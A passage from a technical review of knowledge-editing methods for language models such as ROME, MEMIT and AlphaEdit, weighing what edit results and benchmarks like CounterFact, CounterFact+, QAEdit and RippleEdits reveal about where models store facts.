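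CounterFact's facts are false, which makes them harder to insert, but the test is easier in that the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. A model whose knowledge had been destroyed would score about 50% on every measure. Meng and colleagues increased the number of edits from 1 to 10,000. MEND did well on a single edit but had begun to decline by 6. ROME did well up to 10 and got worse from 32. For small numbers of edits, ROME generalized better than MEMIT, probably because it enforces the new value exactly.

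| After 10,000 CounterFact edits | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| GPT-NeoX, unedited | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 |
| GPT-NeoX, MEMIT | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 |

ROME's scores are at chance, probably in part because of the error in its released code. But MEMIT still leaves facts about neighbouring subjects unchanged more often than the corrected version of ROME does. Its specificity is 73.7% after 10,000 edits, compared with 60% for corrected ROME after 5,000.

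Meng and colleagues also edited batches of up to 700 facts that mixed two relations. They chose pairs of relations in which the subjects, the answers, both or neither were of the same type. In every case the score was close to the average for the two relations edited separately. Facts of the same kind therefore don't seem to interfere with each other more than facts of different kinds. This result fits better with interference that depends on how much the subjects' keys overlap than with each relation having its own small region of the network.

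### Whether a fact still has a place

MEMIT can write a fact into six layers, so perhaps training also spread each fact over those layers. Meng and colleagues found that editing more of the traced layers improved efficacy, generalization and specificity together, and that editing late MLP layers or attention worked considerably worse. They concluded that tracing had found the right region.

But the researchers chose this equal division, and they spread the change because earlier work by Zhu and colleagues suggested that smaller weight changes are more robust. The algorithm doesn't measure how much each layer contributed to "Seattle", so it would divide "Paris" equally over the six layers even if the old answer came from only one. As with ROME, the poor results in late layers may only mean that the edit came too late to affect the answer.

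A rival explanation is that any of these layers can steer the answer. The most useful evidence for this comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), who were trying to improve MEMIT in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*. They replaced the MLP output of one layer at a time in Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, without changing any weights. Adding only the share that MEMIT would assign to the first edited layer raised the new answer's probability by less than 0.1, but adding a change computed specifically for that layer raised it by close to 1. Changes computed for each of the other layers they tested also raised it by close to 1.

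They then edited the weights layer by layer, searching for a fresh target at each layer and stopping the search once the new answer was likely enough. In GPT-J, the search took an average of 10.47 steps at layer 3, 1.68 at layer 4, 0.11 at layer 5 and none after that, so the edit to layer 3 accounted for most of the change. GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 also needed a substantial change in a second layer, but very little in a third.

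Li and colleagues therefore recommend editing only the first and last layers in the range, each with its own computed target. They tested this on Llama 3 with 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. Efficacy rose from 65.7% with ordinary MEMIT to 99.6%, and specificity rose from 51.6% to 83.8%. So the change doesn't need to be spread over the whole range, and in this test spreading it made the results worse.

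This makes it hard to treat MEMIT's success as evidence of spread-out storage. A strong enough new vector can outweigh "Seattle" whether the old answer came from all six layers, from one of them or from somewhere else. The results do show that the later parts of the network can use the new answer from any layer in this range. To learn where the old answer came from, researchers would have to remove a layer's contribution without adding a strong new one, then measure how strongly the model still predicts "Seattle".

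### What repeated edits destroy

Where a fact is stored remains uncertain, but researchers can also ask whether facts are separable, meaning that one can be changed without affecting the rest. Damage too small to notice after one edit may show up after a thousand. Gupta and colleagues edited GPT-J and GPT-2 XL one CounterFact fact at a time, never using a subject twice, and regularly tested the models on the earlier edits and some general language tasks.

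With ROME, nearly every new edit succeeded at first, but the scores for neighbouring subjects fell steadily and the model gradually lost earlier edits. Somewhere between about 100 and 1,000 edits, it suddenly lost almost all of them, along with its ability to do the language tasks. Models edited with MEMIT lost roughly a third as many facts as those edited with ROME, and GPT-J did not suddenly break down until about 1,400 edits.

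The two kinds of forgetting differ as evidence about storage. With ROME, the researchers could reproduce the sudden breakdown by applying the edit that caused it to an unedited model, and they concluded that the method had a fundamental limitation. Two of them later traced the breakdown to the mismatched keys in the code, as the *Rebuilding ROME* experiments showed, so it is not evidence of how models store facts. With MEMIT, an edit that broke the model late in a sequence did not break it when made first, which suggests that the damage had accumulated.

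Gradual forgetting is better evidence, because it remained after the correction to ROME's code and affected facts about unrelated subjects. If each fact had its own weights, editing a fact about the Space Needle couldn't weaken an earlier edit about a Belgian footballer. In a matrix memory it can, because both facts use the same entries and their keys overlap a little. However, researchers had written the forgotten facts into the same layers, and facts learned in training may be stored more redundantly. But the model also got worse at facts about neighbouring subjects, which it had learned in training, and that decline began well before the breakdown.

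### Writing into unused directions

If overlapping keys cause the damage, one remedy is to write only where the old keys don't reach. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, do this with a projection. They take the matrix $K_0K_0^T$ estimated from ordinary text and find the directions in which it is almost zero, meaning that the sampled keys hardly use them. (Exact zeros are rare, so they accept eigenvalues up to 0.01.) With these directions as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$, the projection is $P = \hat U \hat U^T$. Since $PK_0$ is close to zero,

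$$(W + \Delta P)\,K_0 \approx W K_0$$

and the old keys keep their values whatever Δ is. Let $K_p$ contain the keys of earlier edits, and let $S = K_1 K_1^T + K_p K_p^T$ combine them with the new keys. The full update is then

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = R K_1^T P\,(S P + I)^{-1}$$

Including $K_p$ in $S$ protects the earlier edits, and the identity matrix $I$ keeps the update from becoming too large.

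After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on efficacy, 94.2% on generalization and 67.9% on specificity, compared with 65.7%, 64.7% and 51.6% for MEMIT. On six general language tasks, the model performed about as well after 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit as it did before editing. With the other methods, its scores were close to zero by 2,000 edits.

AlphaEdit works by avoiding the old facts rather than separating them, so these results don't prove that facts can be neatly separated. For example, a layer might have a neuron that is almost never active in ordinary text but is slightly active for "Space Needle". AlphaEdit could write the whole change to "Paris" into that neuron's output weights and leave every other weight alone. The model would change its answer, but the weights that had produced "Seattle" would be intact. The edit's success would be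 evidence that the layer has spare room, but little evidence of where the old fact was stored.

AlphaEdit still lowered specificity by more than 20 points from the unedited Llama 3's 89.5%. Its mathematical guarantee covers only the keys in the sample, and the keys of neighbouring subjects evidently extend into the "unused" directions too.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the efficacy, generalization and specificity scores at 2,000 edits. They also found that the edited models often generated incoherent text. Fixing a problem in the text-generation code only partly solved this, and they couldn't determine whether the edits were responsible.

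Suresh and Hariharan then continued to 10,000 edits. By 5,000, efficacy had fallen to between 48% and 49% in all four models, which is chance level. At 10,000 it was still at chance in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 3B, but it had risen to 69.4% in Llama 3 8B and 97.8% in GPT-J. Further edits seem unlikely to repair a model that had lost its earlier ones. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an evaluation error, so the drop at 5,000 may also be unreliable. Performance on their general language tests declined gradually, with the steepest decline in Llama 3 8B.

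The method's success also depends on the model. Its efficacy was 99.8% in Qwen2.5 3B but only 45.3% in Gemma 2 2B. Gemma normalizes each MLP output before adding it to the residual stream, which may distort the change the method computes. The method also failed in Phi-3, but the unedited model was already near chance on the test, so that failure is hard to interpret.

### One at a time or all together

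Strangely, MEMIT could write 10,000 facts into GPT-J in one batch, but writing them one at a time broke the model after about 1,400. Both methods edited the same layers, so those layers can't simply have run out of room.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to weight growth. When each update ignores the earlier ones, the weights in the edited matrix can grow in proportion to the number of edits. If the update protects the keys of earlier edits, as AlphaEdit's does, they grow at most logarithmically. In a batch, growth has a fixed limit because a single calculation balances all the edits against each other. These are upper bounds, but measured weight growth ranked the three approaches in the same order, and general language ability fell as the weights grew.

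They then derived a sequential method that, at every step, produces the same weights as one large batch of all the edits so far. It keeps a running total of $kk^T$ for the old keys and those edits, and takes each new target from the unedited model. The equivalence is exact only if each layer has its own independent targets. The original MEMIT does not meet this condition, because each layer's share depends on the edits before it.

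| Method | Facts per update | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT in GPT-J (Gupta and colleagues) | 1 | Breakdown after about 1,400 edits |
| AlphaEdit in Llama 3 8B (Liu and colleagues) | 1 | Sharp decline after about 2,000 |
| AlphaEdit in Llama 3 8B (Suresh and Hariharan) | 100 | Efficacy 99% at 2,000, at chance by 5,000 |
| Batch-equivalent MEMIT in Qwen3 8B (Liu and colleagues) | 1 | Efficacy 91% at 10,000 |

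The number of updates may matter more than the number of facts. AlphaEdit's original test edited 2,000 facts in batches of 100, which took only 20 updates. Editing the same facts one at a time would take 2,000 updates and be a much harder test.

With the batch-equivalent method, Qwen3 8B's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only slightly, from 72.5% after 1,000 CounterFact edits to 70.5% after 10,000. Efficacy fell from 98.8% to 91.3% over the same range. The score for leaving other facts unchanged, already low, fell from 11.3% to 8.8%.

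So the sudden collapse results largely from how the updates are calculated, and Liu and colleagues avoid it with a better calculation. Their method works because it readjusts the weights for every earlier edit whenever a new one arrives, which would be unnecessary if the facts occupied separate weights.

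## How edits were scored, and the side effects the scores missed

Most of the scores in the last two sections come from two benchmarks, zsRE and CounterFact, and the argument about storage depends heavily on them. If an edit changes a fact in every wording and disturbs nothing else, researchers might infer that they found where the model stored the fact. The scores support that inference only if the benchmarks would have detected a cruder edit, and they missed at least one large side effect.

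### Why zsRE was too easy

zsRE (short for zero-shot relation extraction) is a set of questions with true answers, which De Cao and colleagues and then Mitchell and colleagues adapted for editing. Each record has a question to edit, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated question to check for damage. For example, one record asks when the Panzer 58, a Swiss tank, was commissioned, and the unrelated question is about the end of the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike.

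Several methods score close to 100% on efficacy. In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues measured 99.8% for ROME and 99.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. Because the target answers are true, the model may already have assigned them a high probability, leaving little for the edit to change.

The check for damage is also insensitive. Unedited GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of the unrelated questions correctly. After editing with any of seven methods and variants, it answered between 23.2% and 24.9% correctly. MEND scored 24.1%, almost the same as the unedited model, but on CounterFact it made the model prefer the wrong answer for most neighbouring subjects.

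### What CounterFact measures

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to distinguish a changed fact from a word that the model has merely learned to repeat. It has 21,919 records, each of which asks for a false fact. In one, the headquarters of Gazi University moves from Ankara to Glasgow. The true facts come from ParaRel, the dataset that Dai and colleagues also used, and each false answer comes from another fact with the same relation, so a city replaces a city. The Gazi University record includes:

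- the prompt used for the edit, "The headquarters of Gazi University is in"
- two paraphrases, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in"
- ten neighbourhood prompts about other organizations based in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent
- openings for longer texts, such as "The headquarters of Gazi University is surrounded by restaurants including".

Here *o* is the old answer and *o\** is the new one. The efficacy score is the percentage of edits after which $P[o^*] > P[o]$ on the edited prompt, and the paraphrase score is the corresponding percentage for paraphrases of that prompt. The neighborhood score is the percentage of neighborhood prompts on which $P[o] > P[o^*]$, since the old answer is still correct for those prompts.

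These scores compare only two answers. Suppose the edited model gives "Glasgow" a probability of 2%, "Ankara" 1% and "the" 60% (invented numbers). The edit counts as a success, although the model would be unlikely to name either city next. CounterFact therefore also records the average gap between the two probabilities. After a ROME edit in GPT-2 XL, the new answer leads by 97.9 percentage points on edited prompts and 62.7 on paraphrases. On neighbourhood prompts, the right answer leads by only 5.0 points even before editing, and by 4.2 afterwards.

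The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three percentages. ROME scored 100 for efficacy, 96.4 for paraphrases and 75.4 for neighbourhood prompts in GPT-2 XL, so its combined score is

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{96.4} + \frac{1}{75.4}} = 89.2$$

The ordinary average would be 90.6. The two averages differ much more when a method does badly on one of the three scores. A version of MEND trained on CounterFact scored 100, 97.0 and 5.5, which gives an ordinary average of 67.5 but a harmonic mean of 14.9. The unedited model gets only 78.1% of the neighbourhood prompts right, so a method whose edits always worked and left that score unchanged would have a harmonic mean of 91.5, and ROME comes close to that.

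### ROME and other methods in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues compared the methods on 7,500 records, starting each edit from a fresh copy of the model.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
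| KnowledgeEditor | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 52.2 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Fine-tuning carried over to paraphrases but damaged the neighbours, and constrained fine-tuning did the reverse. Only ROME did well on both.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the right layer, because both the method and the layer vary. To give fine-tuning a fair chance, the researchers tried it at different layers on 50 records. They chose layer 1 for the ordinary version and layer 0 for the constrained one, while ROME edited layer 18.

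Editing with knowledge neurons barely worked. The new answer was more probable than the old one in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% with no edit, and the neighborhood score fell by almost as much as efficacy rose. This is good evidence against using the method to edit GPT-2 XL, but weaker evidence about BERT, the model Dai and colleagues designed it for. The test also used another group's reimplementation with its default settings.

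Unedited GPT-2 XL already gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of the records (first row), so there may have been no correct fact in the model to overwrite in those cases. ROME's edits made the false answer more probable in practically every record, including these. An edit that works equally well whether or not the model had stored the fact can't be good evidence of where the fact was stored.

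The benchmark also scores longer texts for fluency and consistency. The fluency score falls when a text repeats the same pairs and triples of words. The consistency score compares the text's vocabulary with that of Wikipedia articles about things that really have the new property. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for instance, a text scores higher the closer its vocabulary is to that of articles about places in Rome. ROME had the highest consistency score of the methods in the table, but an edit that made the model mention Rome at every opportunity could also score well on this measure.

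Meng and colleagues then asked 15 volunteers to rank texts written after 50 different edits. The volunteers were 1.8 times as likely to find ROME's text more consistent with the new fact than text from constrained fine-tuning, but 1.3 times less likely to find it more fluent. The automatic fluency scores didn't reflect this loss, at 621.9 for ROME and 621.4 for constrained fine-tuning. One edit made Shanghai the twin city of Tirana, the capital of Albania. Given the start of a sentence about the language spoken in Tirana's twin city, ROME's model produced a passage about China's economic slowdown and the falling yuan. All three raters found this text the most consistent and constrained fine-tuning's text the most fluent.

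Before reporting these results, Meng and colleagues wrote that inserting a new triple with both generalization and specificity "would demonstrate fine-grained understanding of the association-storage mechanisms". If the model still gives the new answer when the prompt is reworded, it hasn't just memorized a string, and if answers about neighbouring subjects stay the same, the edit hasn't just made one city more likely everywhere. They concluded that middle MLP layers can store facts that generalize across wordings and stay specific to their subject. That conclusion assumes that the neighbourhood prompts would reveal an edit that wasn't specific.

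### Loud facts

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) found in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* that edits often affect how a model completes unrelated text. They used ROME to edit GPT-2 Medium so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt then mentioned the Louvre before the unrelated sentence "Obama was born in", the model completed that sentence with "Rome". Mentioning the Louvre also raised the scores of related words like "Vatican". They called these side effects "loud facts".

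CounterFact can't detect this because its neighbourhood prompts never mention the edited subject. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore made a harder version, CounterFact+, by putting the edited statement in front of each neighbourhood prompt. For example, one edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The correct answer is French for both the original test prompt, "The native language of Montesquieu is", and the CounterFact+ version, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is".

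| Neighborhood score in GPT-J | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

On the original test, the editing methods score within three points of each other. On CounterFact+, the model edited by ROME assigns the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one two thirds of the time. The results are worse in GPT-2 XL, where ROME's score falls from 0.76 to 0.14 and MEMIT's from 0.77 to 0.32. Each model in these tests had received only one edit, so a single edit is enough to cause this damage.

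Even the unedited GPT-J loses 20 points, so editing does not cause the whole drop. The other cause is probably recency bias. Language models tend to repeat words they have just read, and the added sentence contains the wrong answer. Subtracting those 20 points from each method's drop leaves 26 for ROME, 22 for MEMIT and 5 for constrained fine-tuning. This correction is rough, since the edit and the recency bias could strengthen each other.

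A second measure handles the problem better. For every neighbourhood prompt, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues compared the edited model's whole probability distribution, $P^*$, with the unedited model's, $P$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_w P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}$$

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and the result is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Suppose that for a museum in Paris, the unedited model gives "Paris" 60%, "Rome" 5% and "Vatican" 1%, and the edited model gives them 30%, 5% and 31%, with everything else unchanged. The neighborhood score shows no damage, because "Paris" is still more likely than "Rome". The KL divergence (with natural logarithms) is 0.38, because "Paris" has lost half its probability.

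Both models get the same prompt, including the added sentence, so a tendency to repeat recent words should affect both distributions and largely cancel out when they are compared. Yet in GPT-J, the divergence was about 5 times as large on CounterFact+ as on CounterFact for ROME, 11 times for MEMIT and 1.6 times for constrained fine-tuning, so this tendency can't be the whole explanation.

The sentence that CounterFact+ adds names both the edited subject and the new answer, so we can't tell which one triggers the error. The Obama example is cleaner because the text before "Obama" doesn't mention Rome, but it is a single example. A more informative benchmark would add a neutral sentence about the subject without the new answer.

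Constrained fine-tuning scored best of the three methods on CounterFact+ but did badly on paraphrases. Perhaps it has fewer side effects simply because its edits are weaker. Larger models did better on CounterFact+, but they also did better without any edit, so Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues couldn't tell whether the problem would disappear with scale.

### Why the new answer spreads

The way ROME writes a fact may explain this. Its key represents only the subject's name, so the edited layer produces the new value wherever the name appears. The value stays in the residual stream at that position, where attention can reach it from a later sentence about Obama. The search for the value didn't penalize its effect on later sentences about other people. The usual neighbourhood prompts don't mention the Louvre, so the layer doesn't produce this value and the side effect doesn't appear.

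Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested much of it in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*. They edited GPT-J with ROME, ran it on prompts built like those in CounterFact+, and copied some of its internal outputs into the unedited model. The full edit lowered the right answer's probability by 5.26 percentage points. Copying MLP outputs from six layers near the edited one lowered it by up to 4.59 points, and copying attention outputs from six layers in the middle and upper part of the network lowered it by up to 3.74. ROME changes no attention weights, so the attention layers must be responding to the edited MLP layer's output.

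They also found that the new answer became more likely when some attention heads put more weight on the last token of the edited subject (a correlation of 0.55). To test whether this extra attention was a cause, they replaced the edited model's attention patterns in ten consecutive layers with the unedited model's. The new answer's probability fell by 54.0% on one test of specificity and by 89.6% on another.

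Wang and colleagues then added a penalty to ROME's search for the value, to stop attention heads from attending to the edited subject much more than before. In GPT-J, this raised the neighborhood score on the harder prompts from 30.4% to 49.4%, compared with 62.0% for the unedited model. The paraphrase score fell only from 99.6% to 96.4%. The layer and the method for choosing the key stayed the same, so the excess attention comes partly from the particular value that gradient descent finds. Many different vectors can make the model answer "Rome", and the search apparently tends to find one that attracts too much attention. This is another reason to doubt that ROME replaces the old value with a new one of the same kind.

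Some independent evidence suggests that ROME's value is unnaturally strong. *But is it really in Rome?*, a blog post about early experiments with the method, reports that GPT-2 produced "Rome" much more often after an edit moved the Eiffel Tower there than it had produced "Paris" before the edit. The pattern was less clear for other new locations. Some words may just be easier to bring up than others.

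Wang and colleagues point out that a method can score well on the original tests by recognizing the subject and predicting the new answer while ignoring the relation between them. Every efficacy and paraphrase prompt in CounterFact names the subject and asks for the edited relation, and no neighbourhood prompt names the subject. A model that simply produced "Glasgow" whenever it read "Gazi University" would therefore pass all three tests.

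*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes a failure of this sort. It compares edits of the form "X is Y" with edits of the form "X is not Y". The edited models tend to answer "Y" in both cases, and also when the test question contains "not". A model that had learned the statement should treat the two edits very differently. The edit seems to link the subject to the word "Y", with little influence from the rest of the sentence.

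### How much other answers change

CounterFact+ uses a harder prompt, but its neighborhood score still compares only two answers. That comparison remains in use, for example in *HiEdit* (2026). Liu, Xu and colleagues argue in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) that this comparison is too lenient and that the main alternative, checking for an exact answer, is too strict.

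An unedited Llama 3 8B was first asked 2,000 of zsRE's unrelated questions. Another language model judged that Llama's answers agreed with the dataset's on only 33% of them. Even on those questions, the dataset's exact wording was Llama's top choice just 0.5% of the time. Llama might answer "MIT" where the dataset has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", or put the right answer in a full sentence.

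Researchers often use a more lenient version with teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and counts how many next tokens it predicts correctly. Llama scored 40.6% on the questions it could answer and 37.6% on the ones it couldn't, so this version isn't much use for testing whether knowledge was preserved. The scores are probably close because a model that has been given "Massachusetts" can guess "Institute of Technology" without knowing anything about the person in the question.

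Liu and colleagues then made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama with MEMIT, varying λ, the weight given to preserving old associations. They compared the usual neighborhood score with a simpler measure, the percentage of neighborhood prompts on which the model's top next token stayed the same.

| λ | Neighborhood score | Same top token | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 89.3 | 100 | 0 |
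| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 0.015 |
| 150,000 | 89.2 | 86.5 | 0.127 |
| 15,000 (usual setting) | 87.7 | 76.8 | 0.431 |
| 1,500 | 87.2 | 74.3 | 0.539 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 0.552 |

Changing λ by a factor of 10,000 moves the neighborhood score by less than 3 points. At the usual setting, the edits change the top token on nearly a quarter of the prompts, although the score suggests they did almost no harm.

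zsRE gives an even stranger result. At the usual setting, the edited model kept its top token on only 43.6% of the unrelated questions, while its score under teacher forcing rose from 38.5% to 43.4%. By the standard measure, writing 2,000 other facts into the model had improved its knowledge of unrelated ones. A more plausible explanation is that the edits, which are all short answers to questions, taught the model to answer in that style. Its rate of exact answers also rose, from 0.2% to 5.2%.

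This explanation also suggests caution about the measures that Liu and colleagues propose. These measures look only at the first token after the question, and they detect any change in behaviour, including harmless ones. If a model switches from "He works at MIT" to "MIT", its top token changes but its knowledge doesn't. The measures are best at showing that a supposedly harmless edit did change something.

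They can also change how methods compare. AlphaEdit and MEMIT have nearly the same neighborhood score in this test, 87.2% and 87.7%, but AlphaEdit kept the top token on 71.2% of prompts and MEMIT on 76.8%. AlphaEdit had done much better than MEMIT when Fang and colleagues wrote 2,000 facts in batches of 100. Here, both methods wrote all 2,000 in one batch, so there were no earlier edits for AlphaEdit to protect.

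Another approach is to test points between real prompts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (*Beyond Local Edits*, 2026) added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, the relation or the whole prompt, and compared the last hidden state before and after editing. Editing GPT-2 XL with AlphaEdit lowered its specificity on CounterFact from 78.7% to 70.1%. Under noise, the hidden states before and after editing had an average similarity of 67.7, where 100 means no change.

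It is hard to say how much of that drift is damage, because a slightly altered version of the edited prompt is close to a paraphrase, and a good edit should change the model's response to paraphrases. Noisy embeddings also never occur in ordinary use. Zhang and Nanda raised the same objection to noise in causal tracing.

### When the model has to answer on its own

The scores for successful edits have similar problems. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets into a benchmark called QAEdit. They used editing methods to correct a model's wrong answers, then let the model answer as it would in ordinary use. Six methods had an average success rate of 38.5% in Llama 2 7B, compared with around 96% reported in earlier evaluations.

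Two methods that add separate memory modules to the model pull that average down, with scores of 1.2% and 21.6%. ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%. New questions aren't the main cause of the decline, because scores on the old benchmarks fell as well. In Llama 3 8B, ROME dropped from 99.9% to 87.7% on CounterFact and from 99.6% to 82.0% on zsRE. (The tests used the corrected version of ROME and made one edit at a time.)

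Yang and colleagues also changed the test conditions one at a time, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama 3 8B. In order, their results show the score falling as each condition becomes more realistic. Each row keeps the changes above it.

| Test condition | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test, with teacher forcing | 98.5 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Add instructions before the question | 93.0 | 90.7 | 93.7 |
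| Let the model continue from its own words | 85.1 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| Have another model judge the answer as a whole | 78.3 | 70.4 | 75.1 |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 55.6 | 52.9 | 52.8 |

(In the larger experiment on QAEdit, ROME's final score in this model was higher, at 69.1%.)

Teacher forcing hides mistakes, because a model that gets the first word of a name wrong still receives the correct one before predicting the second. But the largest drop comes from the last row, which removes the usual test's practice of cutting the answer off at the length of the correct one. Without the cut, one edited model answered a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and kept repeating the name. Another correctly named Mary Kom as a member of India's upper house of parliament, but then described her as the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics.

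The repetition looks like another loud fact, in which the edited subject is still in the context and keeps making the model produce the same name. But editing may not be the only cause. Llama 3 8B is a base model, trained to continue text rather than to answer and stop, and fine-tuned models had the same problem. Yang and colleagues edited only questions that the model had originally answered wrong, so we don't know how often the judge would have rejected an unedited model's correct answer because of the text that followed it.

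For the question of storage, the results mean the edits are real but less complete than the published scores suggest. In most cases ROME's new answer appears when the model has to produce it unaided, which wouldn't happen if the edit worked only under teacher forcing. The evidence that MEMIT can write thousands of facts is weaker. When Yang and colleagues wrote 1,000 QAEdit facts into Llama 3, MEMIT did best with all of them in a single batch, but still scored below 30%.

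Scoring an edit by comparing two answers can exaggerate success even more. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026), which teaches models new facts by fine-tuning rather than with ROME, reported a success rate of 95.7% when the test ranked the possible answers but 19.6% when the model had to generate one. ROME's large probability gaps on CounterFact suggest that its scores are less exaggerated on the exact prompt used for the edit. However, in *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues found very little relationship between the usual scores on the next few words and scores on longer passages.

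*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) follows Yang and colleagues in adding a stricter test, where the model generates its own answer, but keeps the older scores too. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) reports that teacher forcing is still common. It also raises the problem that all of these tests examine only the text a model produces, which changing the test conditions would not solve. A model that answers "Glasgow" every time, in its own words, may still hold the information that Gazi University is in Ankara.

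## Ripple effects: whether implied facts change too

The tests in the last section cover the edited fact or facts that should stay the same. But changing one fact should change others too. If the Space Needle is in Paris, it is in France, and a ticket to the top is priced in euros. After an edit to the city, a model that works out the tower's country from its city should answer "France", but one that learned the country separately might still answer "the United States", even if the edit was perfect. The result of a test on implied facts therefore depends on how the model organizes its knowledge as well as on the quality of the edit.

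Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these further changes ripple effects. Some edits should have many more of them than others. Editing a model to place Rome in France instead of Italy should also change the Colosseum's country, the language spoken in Rome and much else, whereas giving the musician Prince another sibling should change only a few facts about his family.

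### Six tests of one edit

Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark, RippleEdits, around six criteria. The table applies them to an edit that gives Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Facts that follow from a rule about the relation | Carminowe now has Prince as a sibling |
| Compositionality I | The edited fact combined with a fact about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's |
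| Compositionality II | The edited fact combined with a fact that leads to the subject | The founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) now has Carminowe as a sibling |
| Subject aliasing | The same fact under another name | Prince Roger Nelson has the new sibling too |
| Preservation | Other correct answers to the same question | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother is still the same person |

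The benchmark has 2,000 edits that add recent facts from Wikidata, 1,000 false edits to randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 to popular ones. These add up to 4,000, but the paper's abstract gives the total as 5,000. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 test questions on average.

The scores count only successful edits, and only questions that the model could answer before the edit, so a low score can't come from a failed edit or from facts the model never knew. In GPT-2 XL, this filter kept 29% of the questions in the recent subset and 71% in the popular one. The model passes a question if the right answer appears anywhere in the next 20 tokens it generates.

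| GPT-2 XL, average of the three subsets | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |
| MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 34.4 |

An unedited model would score 100% on relation specificity, because the test uses only questions the model already answered correctly and the answers shouldn't change. After a ROME edit, the model gets only 37.6% of them right, so it loses most of the other facts about the subject that the benchmark checks. This fits with ROME's key, which represents the subject but not the relation. CounterFact can't detect the loss, because its specificity prompts are all about other subjects.

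Accuracy on aliases was high, at least 86.8% in every setting. Accuracy on logical generalization varied much more. With ROME in GPT-J, it was 53.8% for random subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that edits to popular subjects are harder because more facts depend on those subjects.

### Stating the new fact in the prompt

For comparison, Cohen and colleagues tried in-context editing. They left the weights unchanged and prefaced each question with "Imagine that" followed by the new fact. Averaged over the subsets, this beat ROME by more than 10 points in GPT-NeoX and by 29 points in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

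In-context editing leaves the weights unchanged, so the model must already have the other facts it needs and some ability to combine them with the new one. The model's own limits therefore can't fully explain ROME's low scores. But the comparison gives in-context editing an advantage, because the prompt contains the new answer. On questions about an alias or about the founder of Paisley Park Records, the correct response is "Nicholas Carminowe", and the model could copy the name without any reasoning. Compositionality I is a better test because Carminowe's profession isn't in the prompt.

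The researchers also sorted 200 failures for each method and model into three kinds.

| Failures in LLaMA | ROME | In-context editing |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives the old answer | 20.5% | 11% |
| The model doesn't commit itself ("unknown", "a mystery") | 45% | 71% |
| The model gives another wrong answer or irrelevant text | 34.5% | 18% |

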